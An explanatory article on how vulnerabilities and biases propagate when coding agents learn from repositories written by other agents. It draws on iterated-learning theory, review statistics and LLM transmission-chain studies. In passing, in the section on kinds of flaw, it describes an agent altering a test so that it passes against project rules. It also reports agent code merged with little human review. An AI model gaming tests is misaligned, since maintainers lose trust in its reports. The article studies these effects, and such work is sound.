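# How flaws and biases propagate when AI agents learn from repositories written by AI agents

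## How agents come to learn from code that other agents wrote

Programmers keep a software project in a repository, which stores the versions of its code, tests, documentation and instructions. AI agents now write a growing share of this content. These agents are language models that use tools to read files, edit them and run commands to finish a task. They also learn from repositories, both because they study how a project does things before adding to it and because AI companies train new models on public code. As a result, agents learn from what other agents wrote. This is usually useful, but agents can also pick up mistakes this way, and it is not obvious whether a mistake becomes more common, persists at a low level or disappears after many rounds.

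### What a coding agent does in a repository

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a feature. The agent lists folders, searches for function names that resemble the task and opens the files that look relevant. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can work only with the text in view, called its context, and that the tools' output is added to it. So once the agent opens a file, that file can influence every line the model writes afterwards. The agent then writes its code, builds it, runs the tests, corrects what fails and commits the result, recording the change in the project's history. On shared projects it usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can merge or reject.

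Good human contributors also use neighbouring files as examples, because a project in which every file handled errors differently would be hard to maintain. But nothing in a file marks which of its features are deliberate conventions and which are accidents nobody noticed.

Agents' code also stays in repositories long enough for other agents to learn from it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source repositories. By the end of 2025, at least five months after each merge, later commits had changed or deleted 34.5% of the human lines. The figure was 24.1% for assistants that a developer supervises, mainly Copilot and Codex, and 38.0% for Devin, a more autonomous agent. These percentages weight every pull request equally. When every line is weighted equally instead, the difference between agents and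 humans is no longer statistically significant. Under either weighting, well over half of the agents' lines remained unchanged.

Code is only part of what agents leave behind, and machines can check some of the rest much better than others.

| What agents leave | What a machine can check | What it mostly cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether it builds and passes the tests | Faults that no test looks for; poor design |
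| Tests | Whether they run, and which lines they exercise | Whether they test the right thing |
| Comments | Very little | Whether the comment matches the code |
| Documentation | Dead links, examples that fail to run | Wrong explanations |
| Instruction files for later agents | Format; whether a named command or package exists | Whether the advice is any good |
| Notes and plans | Very little | Whether the note is still true |

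Passing tests are weaker evidence of correct code when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, as is often the case, because it will probably overlook the same cases in both. Documentation is even more exposed to uncaught errors. In a sample of 1,997 pull requests that touched documentation, *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) attributes 1,478 to agents and 519 to humans. In 34.5% of cases, no human deleted anything from the files after the agent had added to them.

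### The reading route and the training route

In a hypothetical C project that receives messages over a network, each message begins with its length in bytes. An agent writes a function, `read_name`, that copies that many bytes into a 256-byte buffer without first rejecting lengths over 256. The tests pass because they use short names like "Maria", and the maintainer merges the change. Anyone who sends a 5,000-byte message can now overwrite adjacent memory, which may be enough to take over the program.

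A month later, a developer wants the project to receive street addresses too. A second agent searches the repository, finds `read_name` and writes `read_address` the same way, again with no check. A third agent, asked to add phone numbers, finds two functions without checks, so the omission looks like the project's convention. This is the reading route, in which an agent learns from a repository by reading it during a task, while the model's weights (the numbers set during training) don't change. Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested a single step of this kind with real agents and found that insecure existing code led them to write vulnerable code more often.

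Flaws can spread quickly when agents read each other's code, since each round takes only as long as a task, but they don't spread far. If someone repairs both functions before the third agent arrives, that agent finds only good examples. The omission also stays within the project unless someone copies the code elsewhere.

Now suppose that the repository is public and an AI company downloads it along with millions of others. The company filters the files and trains a new model on what remains. This is the training route: the repository's contents help to set the weights of a later model. One copy of `read_name` among so much code will hardly matter. If thousands of projects contain the same omission, however, the new model may become slightly more likely to leave out the check, and it may do so in a project that never contained `read_name` at all. Each round takes months. Repairing the original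 repository does nothing for models that have already learned from it. (Repeated training on model output can also do broader damage, the loss of rare patterns and later of quality that researchers call model collapse.)

The two routes can reinforce each other. A model with a slight tendency to skip the check writes the first bad example in a new repository, agents working there read and copy it, and the copies go into the next training set. This full loop is an extrapolation, since researchers have measured parts of each route but few have followed one flaw through many generations of a real repository.

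### Kinds of flaw

The missing length check is a vulnerability, a defect that an attacker could exploit. It does no harm in ordinary use, so ordinary tests miss it, but a scanner or a hostile test can expose it.

A false statement in documentation is harder to catch because it does not affect how the program builds or runs. If the project's manual wrongly describes `read_name` as safe for messages of any length, a later agent that reads the manual but not the function will rely on the claim, and may remove a check elsewhere because the manual makes it look redundant.

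Poor structure means code that works but is awkward to change. If the second agent had pasted the whole of `read_name` into `read_address` instead of writing one shared function, every test would still pass. The problem would appear later, when someone had to fix the same fault in a dozen places and missed one. Habits of style, such as commenting every line or favoring one way of naming variables, may do no harm. They are still worth tracking because they show how readily agents imitate what they read, even when the choice doesn't affect whether the code passes its tests.

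Unlike all of these flaws, a broken rule can occur in good code. For example, an agent might alter a test to make it pass even though the project forbids this. If the maintainer merges the change, the project's history then contains an accepted example of the forbidden conduct. A script can detect violations of some rules, such as an edit to a test file, but not others, such as a half-hearted response to "explain your reasoning".

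Later agents seldom learn from a flaw that crashes the program on its first run, because building, testing and merging remove such obvious mistakes. The mistakes that remain in the code are disproportionately ones that those checks fail to catch.

### How much new code agents write

There is no good industry-wide figure for how much code agents write. The most widely cited figure is Google's 75%, which Sun and colleagues give as the share of the company's new code that is "agent-generated". But in April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of new code was "AI-generated", up from 25% in 2024 and 50% the previous autumn (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). That term can cover both a line that an engineer accepts from an autocomplete tool and a feature that an agent builds alone. On an earnings call the same month, Pichai described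 "truly agentic workflows" as something the company was still shifting to (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026). By October he considered the percentage no longer relevant, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead (Fraga, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, 2026).

Surveys cover more companies but rely on what people report about themselves. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 68% used agents at work daily and 90% at least weekly. The survey also measured how much of the code agents wrote, which matters more here. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (JetBrains, 2026) reports that developers attributed on average about 47% of the previous month's code wholly to agents, 38% to themselves with AI assistance and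 27% to themselves alone. These shares total 112% because respondents chose ranges and the analysts took midpoints; scaling the total to 100% would put the agents' share nearer 42%. About 22% of developers had agents write more than four-fifths of their code. Those working mainly in C and C++, where a missing length check does the most damage, relied on agents least and wrote 38% of their code by hand.

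Other surveys give different numbers, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives a sensible reason not to average them, which is that they ask different people about different things. For example, the code-analysis company Sonar reported 42% for 2025, but its question covered code that AI had "significantly assisted", and all respondents already used AI at work.

Public repositories suggest a much smaller share. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that commits attributed to AI made up 1.6% of non-bot activity in the projects it tracked in December 2025, and 6.7% by March 2026. This count misses agents whose work is committed under a developer's own name, so 6.7% is better treated as a minimum. It also covers open source, whereas JetBrains asked about paid work. Agents were probably writing roughly two-fifths of professional code by mid-2026,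 though the share varied widely and the underlying figure is uncertain.

### Who reviews it

Review is the obvious place to stop a bad example before anyone copies it. Sun and colleagues write that developers review agents' changes "at a decreasing rate", but the evidence for that is mixed.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset that ends in August 2025. They found no recorded review on 61.38% of them. Of those with a recorded review, 58.77% had been reviewed only by AI tools. By their counts, only about 16% of all the pull requests had any recorded review by a human. Much of that low rate reflects the kind of project. In repositories where the data also contained human pull requests, people had reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and about 31% of the humans'. The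 content of the reviewers' comments differed more than the review rates did. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, compared with fewer than 2% on humans' pull requests.

A person may have reviewed a pull request even if its public record shows no sign of it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually inspected 364 merged agent pull requests and found neither a feedback loop nor a reviewer's own commits in 288 of them. Human involvement was visible in 1 of 167 Codex pull requests and 29 of 49 Copilot pull requests. Part of that gap may arise because developers using Codex review the task before opening the pull request, which leaves no public record of the review.

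The more recent trend runs against the claim that human review is declining. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% by early 2026, the usual level for human pull requests. They also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, and they warn that their own results can change direction depending on the definitions used. The definition of a reviewer matters particularly, because the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human ones, and it is debatable whether that developer counts as the reviewer or the author.

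So it is safer to say that much agent code is reviewed only by an AI tool or the person who requested it before merging than to say that review is decreasing. When an agent also opens the follow-up fix, people add little to it. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), agents wrote on average 87.4% of the commits added to such fixes before merging, whereas fixes that humans opened contained almost no work marked as an agent's.

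### Spread, settle and wash out

A generation is one step in which an agent or model learns from earlier output and produces output for the next generation. Learning from someone who learned in the same way is called iterated learning, and its theory is older than coding agents. A seeded flaw is a defect or bias present at the start, whether an experimenter added it or it arose by accident.

Let *x*ₙ be the share of work in generation *n* that carries the flaw. The flaw spreads while *x*ₙ grows from one generation to the next, settles if *x*ₙ approaches a steady level above zero, and washes out if *x*ₙ falls towards zero. For example, a flaw whose share goes from 1% to 2%, 4% and then 8% is spreading. The share cannot exceed 100%, so a flaw that spreads must eventually settle, possibly at 100%, or decline.

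These terms describe a flaw's share of the code, which can fall even as the danger grows. Suppose the invented project grows from 100 message-reading functions, 10 of them without a length check, to 400 functions, 20 of them without one. The flaw is washing out, since its share has halved from 10% to 5%, but an attacker has twice as many places to get in.

A steady flaw rate also doesn't prove that agents are copying the flaw from existing code. If agents forget the check in 3% of functions even when every example they read is sound, a repository will stay near 3% whether or not the flaw was seeded. To show that the seeded flaw persists, an experimenter has to run the same tasks in a repository that began clean and compare the results.

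## What chains of learners do to small biases

Linguists and psychologists studying human language worked out how to separate a seed's effect from the effect of learners' own habits. People learn a language from others who learned it the same way, a process called iterated learning, and linguists wanted to know why languages have so much in common. One possible answer is that many rounds of learning magnify learners' slight preferences. Researchers test this with transmission chains, in which each participant's output becomes the next participant's input. The mathematics of iterated learning also applies to agents that copy code, provided they meet its conditions, because it doesn't depend on speech or human minds.

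### Two ways to choose from the same evidence

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies what happens when every learner in a chain follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Each learner starts with a prior, a probability for every hypothesis before seeing any data. After seeing the previous learner's output, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the chance that the hypothesis would have produced that output, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The rescaled values form the posterior.

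Griffiths and Kalish treat the prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis, whether that comes from inborn belief, past experience with other data, or something else. A language model's prior would come mostly from training.

The learner still has to choose a hypothesis from the posterior, and how it chooses changes where the chain ends up. A sampler picks each hypothesis with its posterior probability, so it adopts a 70% hypothesis seven times in ten. A maximiser always picks the most likely one.

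Suppose there are two ways to write a certain kind of function, A and B, and every learner has a prior of 60% for A. Each learner sees one function by the previous learner, who slips and writes the wrong variant 5% of the time. After seeing an A, the learner's posterior for A is

0.95 × 0.6 / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4) ≈ 0.97.

After seeing a B, the same calculation gives about 0.07. Samplers therefore copy most of the time. When one learner holds B, the next adopts A about 11.8% of the time. When one holds A, the next adopts B about 7.9% of the time. Because learners switch from B to A more readily than from A to B, the share holding A settles at exactly 60%, where equal numbers switch each way. If the first learner holds B, the chance of finding A is 40% after five generations, 53% after ten and 59% after twenty. If the first learner holds A, the chance falls towards the same 60%.

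Griffiths and Kalish proved that samplers converge on their prior with any number of hypotheses and any amount of data. The core of the proof is short. Suppose the previous learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. Then each possible set of data *d* turns up with its average probability P(*d*), and the next learner adopts hypothesis *h* with probability

Σ P(*h*|*d*) P(*d*) = Σ P(*d*|*h*) P(*h*) = P(*h*),

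where the sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all the data that *h* could produce add up to 1. So a chain that reaches the prior stays there. A standard theorem adds that it will get there from any start, as long as learners can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other and don't cycle between them in a fixed rhythm. Intuitively, the seed enters the chain once, while the prior acts on every learner.

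Maximisers behave differently. With 5% errors, seeing an A makes A the likelier hypothesis and seeing a B makes B likelier, so a maximiser copies what it sees. Slips are equally common in both directions, so the chain ends up split evenly between A and B, and the 60% preference for A has no effect. With 45% errors, A is still 55% likely after a maximiser sees a B, so it picks A every time. This happens whenever the error rate is above 40%, because a single B is then too weak to outweigh the prior.

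Neither result looks much like a weak bias growing strong, which requires some of the evidence to be uninformative. Suppose half the functions that learners see would look the same under either variant, and the other half point to the wrong variant 5% of the time, as before. A maximiser that sees an uninformative example picks A because the prior favours it. Learners then switch from B to A 52.5% of the time and from A to B only 2.5% of the time, so A's share settles at about 95%.

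| What each learner sees | Samplers' long-run share of A | Maximisers' long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|
| One example, wrong 5% of the time | 60% | 50% |
| One example, wrong 45% of the time | 60% | 100% |
| One example, uninformative half the time and otherwise wrong 5% of the time | 60% | 95% |

By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, maximisers in the last row end at 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%, so a 51 to 49 preference for A leads to the same outcome as a 90 to 10 preference.

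It isn't obvious which kind of learner a coding agent resembles. Developers can set a language model to draw each word at random according to the model's probabilities, or always to take the most likely one. This setting doesn't settle the question, because choosing words one at a time is different from choosing a hypothesis about how a project does things.

### Bottlenecks

Before this proof existed, computer simulations of language change had repeatedly produced regular languages when learners saw few examples. This was puzzling because nobody had built in a strong preference for regularity. If learners were samplers, the number of examples should have made no difference.

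In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* (2006), Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths traced the discrepancy to maximising. Their toy languages assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as a real language might assign verbs to different past-tense patterns. There are 256 such languages, and four of them are fully regular, meaning that they put every meaning in the same class. The learners' prior favoured regularity only slightly. Each fully regular language had a prior probability of 0.58%, against 0.34% for each language that put every meaning in a different class. The four regular languages together held about 2% of the prior, but when maximisers learned from ten examples each, with a 5% error rate, they made up 58% of the long-run outcomes. That share rose to 70% with six examples and 84% with three.

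The bottleneck is the limited number of examples each learner sees. A rule survives easily because the learner can apply it everywhere after seeing one example, but an exception survives only if the learner happens to see it. Common exceptions are therefore more likely to last. The ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses, and when Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more common than others, irregular forms persisted mainly among the common ones.

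An agent's context is a bottleneck too, since an agent that opens three files in a large project learns the project's habits from those three. If the toy-language results extend to code, a convention found everywhere should pass easily from agent to agent, while a deliberate exception in one rarely opened file may be lost. If most functions omit a needed length check and only one includes it, agents would then tend to copy the omission.

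Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths developed the argument in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007), adding that cultural transmission can shield the strength of a bias from natural selection, because a weak bias and a strong one can lead to the same language. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes a simulation in which the biases themselves evolve. One population began with learners able to acquire only one type of language, and another with learners who had no preference. Both ended with a very weak bias and almost everyone speaking the favoured type.

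We therefore can't infer the strength of a bias from the output at the end of a chain. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* argues that a feature's presence in nearly every language is not enough to show a correspondingly strong constraint in the human mind. Similarly, if nine-tenths of a repository shares a flaw, the model that wrote it may have only a faint preference for that flaw. A single-step test that finds a faint preference also doesn't show that the preference is harmless.

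### The two-state chain

For a flaw that is either present or absent, two numbers describe the whole chain, and nobody needs to know anyone's prior. Let *u* be the chance that clean input yields flawed output, and *v* the chance that flawed input yields clean output. If *x*ₙ is the flawed share in generation *n*, the next share is

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *u*(1 − *x*ₙ) + (1 − *v*)*x*ₙ = *u* + (1 − *u* − *v*)*x*ₙ.

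The flawed share *x* stops changing when new flaws appear as fast as old ones disappear, or when *u*(1 − *x*) = *vx*. Solving for *x* gives the long-run share, *u*/(*u* + *v*). Each generation multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − *u* − *v*. Griffiths and Kalish derive both results for a pair of competing languages.

If agents introduce the flaw into 2% of clean work (*u* = 0.02) and remove it from 10% of flawed work (*v* = 0.10), the long-run share of flawed work is 0.02/0.12, or 16.7%. The seed's influence is multiplied by 0.88 each generation, so it halves about every 5.4 generations.

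| Generation | Flawed share if all work began flawed | Flawed share if all work began clean | Difference due to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2% | 88 points |
| 5 | 61% | 8% | 53 points |
| 10 | 40% | 12% | 28 points |
| 20 | 23% | 15% | 8 points |
| 50 | 17% | 17% | under 1 point |

The chain is settling at the same level in both columns of shares. Seen alone, the first column would look like a flaw washing out over 20 generations, and the second like a flaw spreading. The last column is what an experiment with a clean control measures, and it always shrinks to zero if *u* + *v* is strictly between 0 and 2.

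The percentages describe many chains together. In a single chain, where each function is modelled on the one before, each function is either flawed or clean. With these numbers, the chain on average stays clean for 50 generations, then picks up the flaw and keeps it for 10. It is therefore flawed in 10 of every 60 generations, which is again 16.7%.

The ratio of *u* to *v* determines where the share settles, and their sum determines how quickly. If both were ten times smaller, the long-run share would still be 16.7%, but the seed's influence would take about 57 generations to halve. In a project lasting only 20 generations, the seed would then matter more than the long-run share. If agents never introduce the flaw themselves (*u* = 0) but sometimes remove it, the share falls toward zero whatever the seed. If they never remove it (*v* = 0), even a tiny *u* eventually pushes the share toward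 100%.

Small differences in *u* are hard to measure but have a large effect on the long-run share. In the example, lowering *u* from 2% to 1% reduces that share from 16.7% to 9.1%, yet an experimenter would need thousands of trials to tell a 1% rate from a 2% rate with confidence.

### Chains of people

Psychologists have run chains in the laboratory to test whether the predictions hold for people, who are not ideal Bayesian learners. One experiment used 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Each student saw horizontal bars and guessed the height of the vertical bar that went with each one. During training, the correct height appeared after every guess. The test that followed gave no such feedback, and a student's test answers became the correct heights in the next student's training. The chains ran for nine generations, with eight chains for each of four starting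 patterns. In the first pattern, height increased with length. In the second, it decreased. The third was a U-shaped curve, and the fourth was random.

Earlier work had shown that people find the first pattern, a rising straight line, the easiest to learn. Of the 32 chains, 28 ended with this pattern, usually reaching it within a few generations. Eight had started with it, and 20 of the other 24 moved to it, including most of those that began with random pairs. Three chains ended with a falling line, and one had not settled.

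The seed had very little effect by the end, much as the theory predicts. But nine generations and 32 chains are too few to measure the long-run distribution precisely. The outcome also doesn't show whether people are samplers or maximisers, because samplers with a strong preference for rising lines would produce it and maximisers with a weaker preference could too.

Nobody in that experiment chose whom to learn from. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, 2013) separates two forces in cultural change. Learners' errors and biases resemble mutation, while people's choice of whom to copy resembles natural selection. That choice can preserve something that learners' biases would otherwise eliminate.

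Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues tested this on 3,450 people in 20 populations over 12 generations (*Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*). Participants had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, and earned more for using fewer comparisons. From the second generation on, they could learn from people in the generation before. Participants in only half of the populations saw how well each potential teacher had scored.

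Two methods became common. Selection sort runs through a fixed list of 15 comparisons, always works and is easy to explain. In gnome sort, the results so far determine the next comparison. It sometimes needs only five comparisons, but it is harder to describe and learn. In the first generation, when everyone worked alone, 26 of 150 people used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort. By the last few generations, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations in which scores were hidden, and gnome sort dominated eight of the ten in which people could see scores.

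Gnome sort remained hard to pass on even there. Of the people who learned from a high performer, 64.9% did not become high performers. It survived because so many people chose to learn from its users that enough of them picked it up. A follow-up study found that people learned complex methods mainly from demonstrations and that written descriptions helped less. If agents learn similarly, a sound example in the code may help more than a paragraph of advice in the documentation, though a study of people sorting images is weak evidence for that.

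Selective copying preserves whatever raises the visible score. In this experiment, the score measured how well people did the task. In a repository, the visible signs of quality are usually passing tests and a maintainer's decision to merge. `read_name` passed its tests and was merged without a length check, so an agent that copies only from merged, well-tested code would not avoid that flaw, and might learn it from the project's most respected files.

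*Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, by Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, studies a case where copying makes people both more accurate and more biased. In the first experiment, 2,400 people saw displays of 100 blue and green dots for one second each and judged which colour was more common. Everyone earned money for correct answers. Some also earned a bonus for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered, so they had a reason to hope for that colour but no reason to report it. Each colour was the right answer half the time. People worked in eight successive waves of eight, and those in the social networks saw how the previous wave had voted on the same display.

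Among people with the colour bonus, those working alone chose their favoured colour 56.2% of the time, and those in networks chose it 61.8% of the time. Accuracy also rose, from 60.8% to 64.6%. In Hardy and colleagues' model, accuracy rises because other people's votes carry real information about the dots, and bias rises because viewers don't correct for the bias they share with the voters. An agent reading a repository is in much the same position, because the code rarely shows which of its author's habits the reader shares.

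Their remedy was to change which votes people saw. A statistical model estimated how biased each voter was, and an algorithm then gave each vote a weight proportional to

(chance of that vote in the wider population) / (chance of that vote from this person).

Suppose a person votes green 80% of the time on a display where the wider population would vote green 60% of the time. That person's green votes get a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and their blue votes get 0.4/0.2 = 2. The algorithm uses these weights to draw a new sample of votes, without needing the right answer, so the next wave might see that six of eight people chose green instead of seven. In two further experiments, the first with 2,464 people, this resampling reduced the amplification of bias while keeping the benefits of shared information.

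A search tool for coding agents could do something similar by giving less weight to examples that repeat one model's habits. It would need to know which model wrote each example and to estimate each model's habits from code that model wrote independently. Resampling also can't recover an alternative that has vanished from the repository, as would happen if every function lacked the length check.

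### Where the assumptions fail

The convergence proof assumes that all learners share one prior. A real repository may host agents built on several different models, and the result is usually not the average of what each would produce alone. Suppose half the agents copy faithfully, with *u* = 0.01 and *v* = 0.04, and alone would settle at 20% flawed. The other half often ignore what they read, with *u* = 0.40 and *v* = 0.10, and alone would settle at 80%. If each new piece of work goes to either kind at random, the average *u* is 0.205 and the average *v* is 0.07. The mixture settles at about 75%, well above the midpoint of 50%, because the faithful copiers also pass on flaws that the other agents introduce.

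*Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports a similar result from Navarro and colleagues, who found that the stronger biases dominated when a chain mixed learners with different biases. A project's long-run habits may therefore depend heavily on the agent that follows existing code least closely, even if that agent does only part of the work.

The simple chain also leaves out evidence from outside, such as whether code compiles and whether flaws fail tests or cause trouble in use. Suppose that in the example with a 16.7% long-run share, a scanner catches 30% of flawed output in every generation and someone fixes what it catches. The effective *u* falls from 0.02 to 0.014 and the effective *v* rises from 0.10 to 0.37, so the flawed share settles at 3.6%. The scanner misses most flaws but still cuts the long-run share by nearly four-fifths, because later agents can't copy the flaws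 it removes. This reduction doesn't apply to flaws that no check can detect.

Another assumption is that *u* and *v* stay the same however common the flaw becomes. They may well change, because an agent usually reads several examples, and three bad ones are more persuasive than one. Suppose each new function follows the majority of three functions chosen at random from the previous generation, but does the opposite 5% of the time. In a large repository where 40% of functions begin flawed, the share falls to about 6% within ten generations. If 60% begin flawed, it rises to about 94%. Both levels are attractors, states towards which the chain moves from many starting points, and which one the repository reaches here depends on the seed. If each agent read only one function, the share would drift to 50% from either start.

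Finally, the theory assumes that each generation replaces the one before, but most code in a repository stays unchanged from one task to the next. If agents rewrite only a tenth of the functions in each round, using existing functions as models, the flawed share in the two-state example still settles at 16.7%, but the seed's influence takes about 57 rounds to halve instead of 5.4. A bad example can therefore affect a project for most of its working life, even when its influence would eventually fade in theory.

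## Language models passing text down a chain

Researchers have also run transmission chains with language models in place of people. Most of these experiments use ordinary prose, without a repository or tools, but they show what happens over dozens of steps. A few measure how much accuracy falls at each step.

### The telephone game

In the children's game of telephone, a whispered message changes as it passes along a line of players. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Flowers team at the French computing research institute Inria, adapts the game to six language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Every chain began with one of 20 human texts, which included scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. The first model received the text and one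 of three instructions: rephrase it without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. A fresh copy of the same model then received the output with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. Each text was used for five chains, giving 100 chains for every pairing of model and instruction.

Software scored each text on four properties. Toxicity is the estimated probability that the text is rude or disrespectful, and positivity runs from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Difficulty is the estimated number of years of schooling a reader needs, and length is measured in characters.

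One starting text was an angry online comment to someone who had sneered at the writer's combat record. After a chain of GPT-3.5 copies had continued the text 50 times, it had become a tender farewell to a dead friend. The chain that took inspiration from the comment ended with advice on forming genuine relationships. Only the rephrasing chain kept to the subject, and in its last text the writer still ended the friendship and complained of arrogance, though more politely.

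To find the attractors, Perez and colleagues compared each text's score at the start with its score after 50 steps and fitted a straight line:

final score = *I* + *s* × starting score.

Texts keep their differences if the slope *s* is near 1 and all end up in about the same place if it is near 0. Applying the line repeatedly predicts the score after 100 steps, 150 steps and so on. When *s* is between −1 and 1, these predictions approach *I*/(1 − *s*), which is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*. The two-state chain for flawed and clean code has the same form, with *I* = *u* and *s* = 1 − *u* − *v*, except that each application of the line here covers 50 steps.

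Suppose *I* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.4 for positivity. The attractor is then at 0.5, with a strength of 0.6. A text that starts at −0.8 would reach −0.02 after 50 steps and 0.29 after 100.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, which is easy to meet because any slope between −1 and 1 counts. A straight line also can't represent two attractors, and the positivity scores from both Llama models split into two clusters. The differences in strength are more informative than the presence of an attractor.

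Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. Attractor strength also depended heavily on the instruction. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. To test whether the freedom to change the text caused this difference, the team asked Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom strengthened the attractors for every property except length. If coding agents behave similarly, a model's habits will affect its code more when it is asked to write a whole new feature than when it is asked to rename a variable.

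Model size had no consistent effect on attractor strength. Llama 3 70B had weaker attractors than Llama 3 8B, but Mixtral's were no weaker than those of the smaller Mistral. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts on average, while Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. When Llama 3 8B and Mistral worked in the same chain, the attractor was often, but not always, between the ones each model had on its own.

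### Why one output can hide a bias

Suppose each step in the positivity example closes the same fraction of the distance to the attractor. That fraction is then about 1.8%, so the first rewrite moves the text from −0.8 to about −0.776. If each rewrite also varies at random by about 0.1, the bias in one step is a quarter of the size of the variation, and nobody would see it by reading a few outputs. After 50 steps, the bias has moved the score by 0.78, while the random variation has grown to about 0.48. The bias grows faster because it always pushes towards the attractor, whereas random changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

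In the experiment, too, the difficulty of texts stayed about the same after one step but changed dramatically over many. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral's first outputs were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic, so the first outputs did not predict which model would be less toxic over a long chain.

### Whether chains end at the prior or at its peak

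Perez and colleagues chose not to assume that language models have priors as people do. Two other groups treated models as Bayesian learners but made different predictions.

Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), studied models that learn from examples in their context. They argue that when those examples come from an identical model with the same prompt, the reader in effect acts as a maximiser, picking the most probable hypothesis and generating new examples from it. Their theorem predicts that a long chain of such learners will settle on a single hypothesis, typically a peak of the prior, so a slight preference would become a fixed habit. This can't be true of every maximiser, because maximisers ended up split evenly between the two variants in the earlier example, where each learner saw one function and slips were rare. The experiments are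 therefore better evidence than the theorem.

In one experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral had to work out which objects turn on a light. Each model saw a few examples, wrote a rule that labelled every object "on", "off" or "undetermined", and produced new examples for the next model. To plant a bias, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added to the prompt a sentence such as "Turn off the screen after the experiment". When the examples gave only weak evidence about the rule, the probability of labelling the screen "off" approached 100% under five of the six prompts.

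The researchers then had a program check each proposed rule against the eight starting examples, so that the model could revise it. They chose examples that fitted two rules equally well, one with the screen "off" and one without. With the newer of two GPT-3.5 versions, this check raised the number of examples the final rule explained from 5.6 to 7.4. But the share of chains ending with the screen "off" also rose, from 80% to 100%, and this share didn't decrease with any model tested. The check couldn't remove the bias because the bias was consistent with all the examples. `read_name` can pass its tests without a length check for the same reason.

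A filter aimed at the bias itself worked better. In another task, models invented acronyms and favoured ones that are common words. When four of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, unfiltered chains ended with about 94% common words. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that weren't common words, chains ended with 25%.

Language that becomes easier to pass on may also become less useful. In *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024), Llama 3 70B models learned made-up words for coloured shapes and passed them on. The vocabularies became easier for later models to learn, but some no longer distinguished the shapes properly.

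Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, instead treat the model as a sampler, whose chain of answers should converge to its whole prior. They can then use a chain to measure beliefs that a single answer would barely reveal. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps with GPT-4 for each question. For one question, GPT-4 read a man's current age and predicted his lifespan. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and that prediction, and GPT-4 predicted again. The answers stopped changing systematically after one to eleven steps, depending on the question.

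The coin version is the most relevant to copied code. GPT-4 was given the results of ten flips and estimated how many of the coin's next 100 flips would be heads. A program then simulated ten flips at that rate for the next step. The coins began with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, but most chains ended with GPT-4 predicting nearly all heads or nearly all tails. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this pattern as GPT-4's prior, which resembles the one that similar experiments found in people.

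However, a learner that just repeated the share of heads it saw would produce much the same pattern. If a fair coin gives seven heads in ten flips, the next coin has a 70% chance of heads, and once a set of ten contains no tails, tails can never return. If *p* is the chance of heads, the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how mixed the flips are, shrinks by a tenth at every step and falls to 28% of its starting value after 12 steps. So an agent that faithfully copies a few examples can help a flaw spread throughout a repository, or disappear from it, by chance alone.

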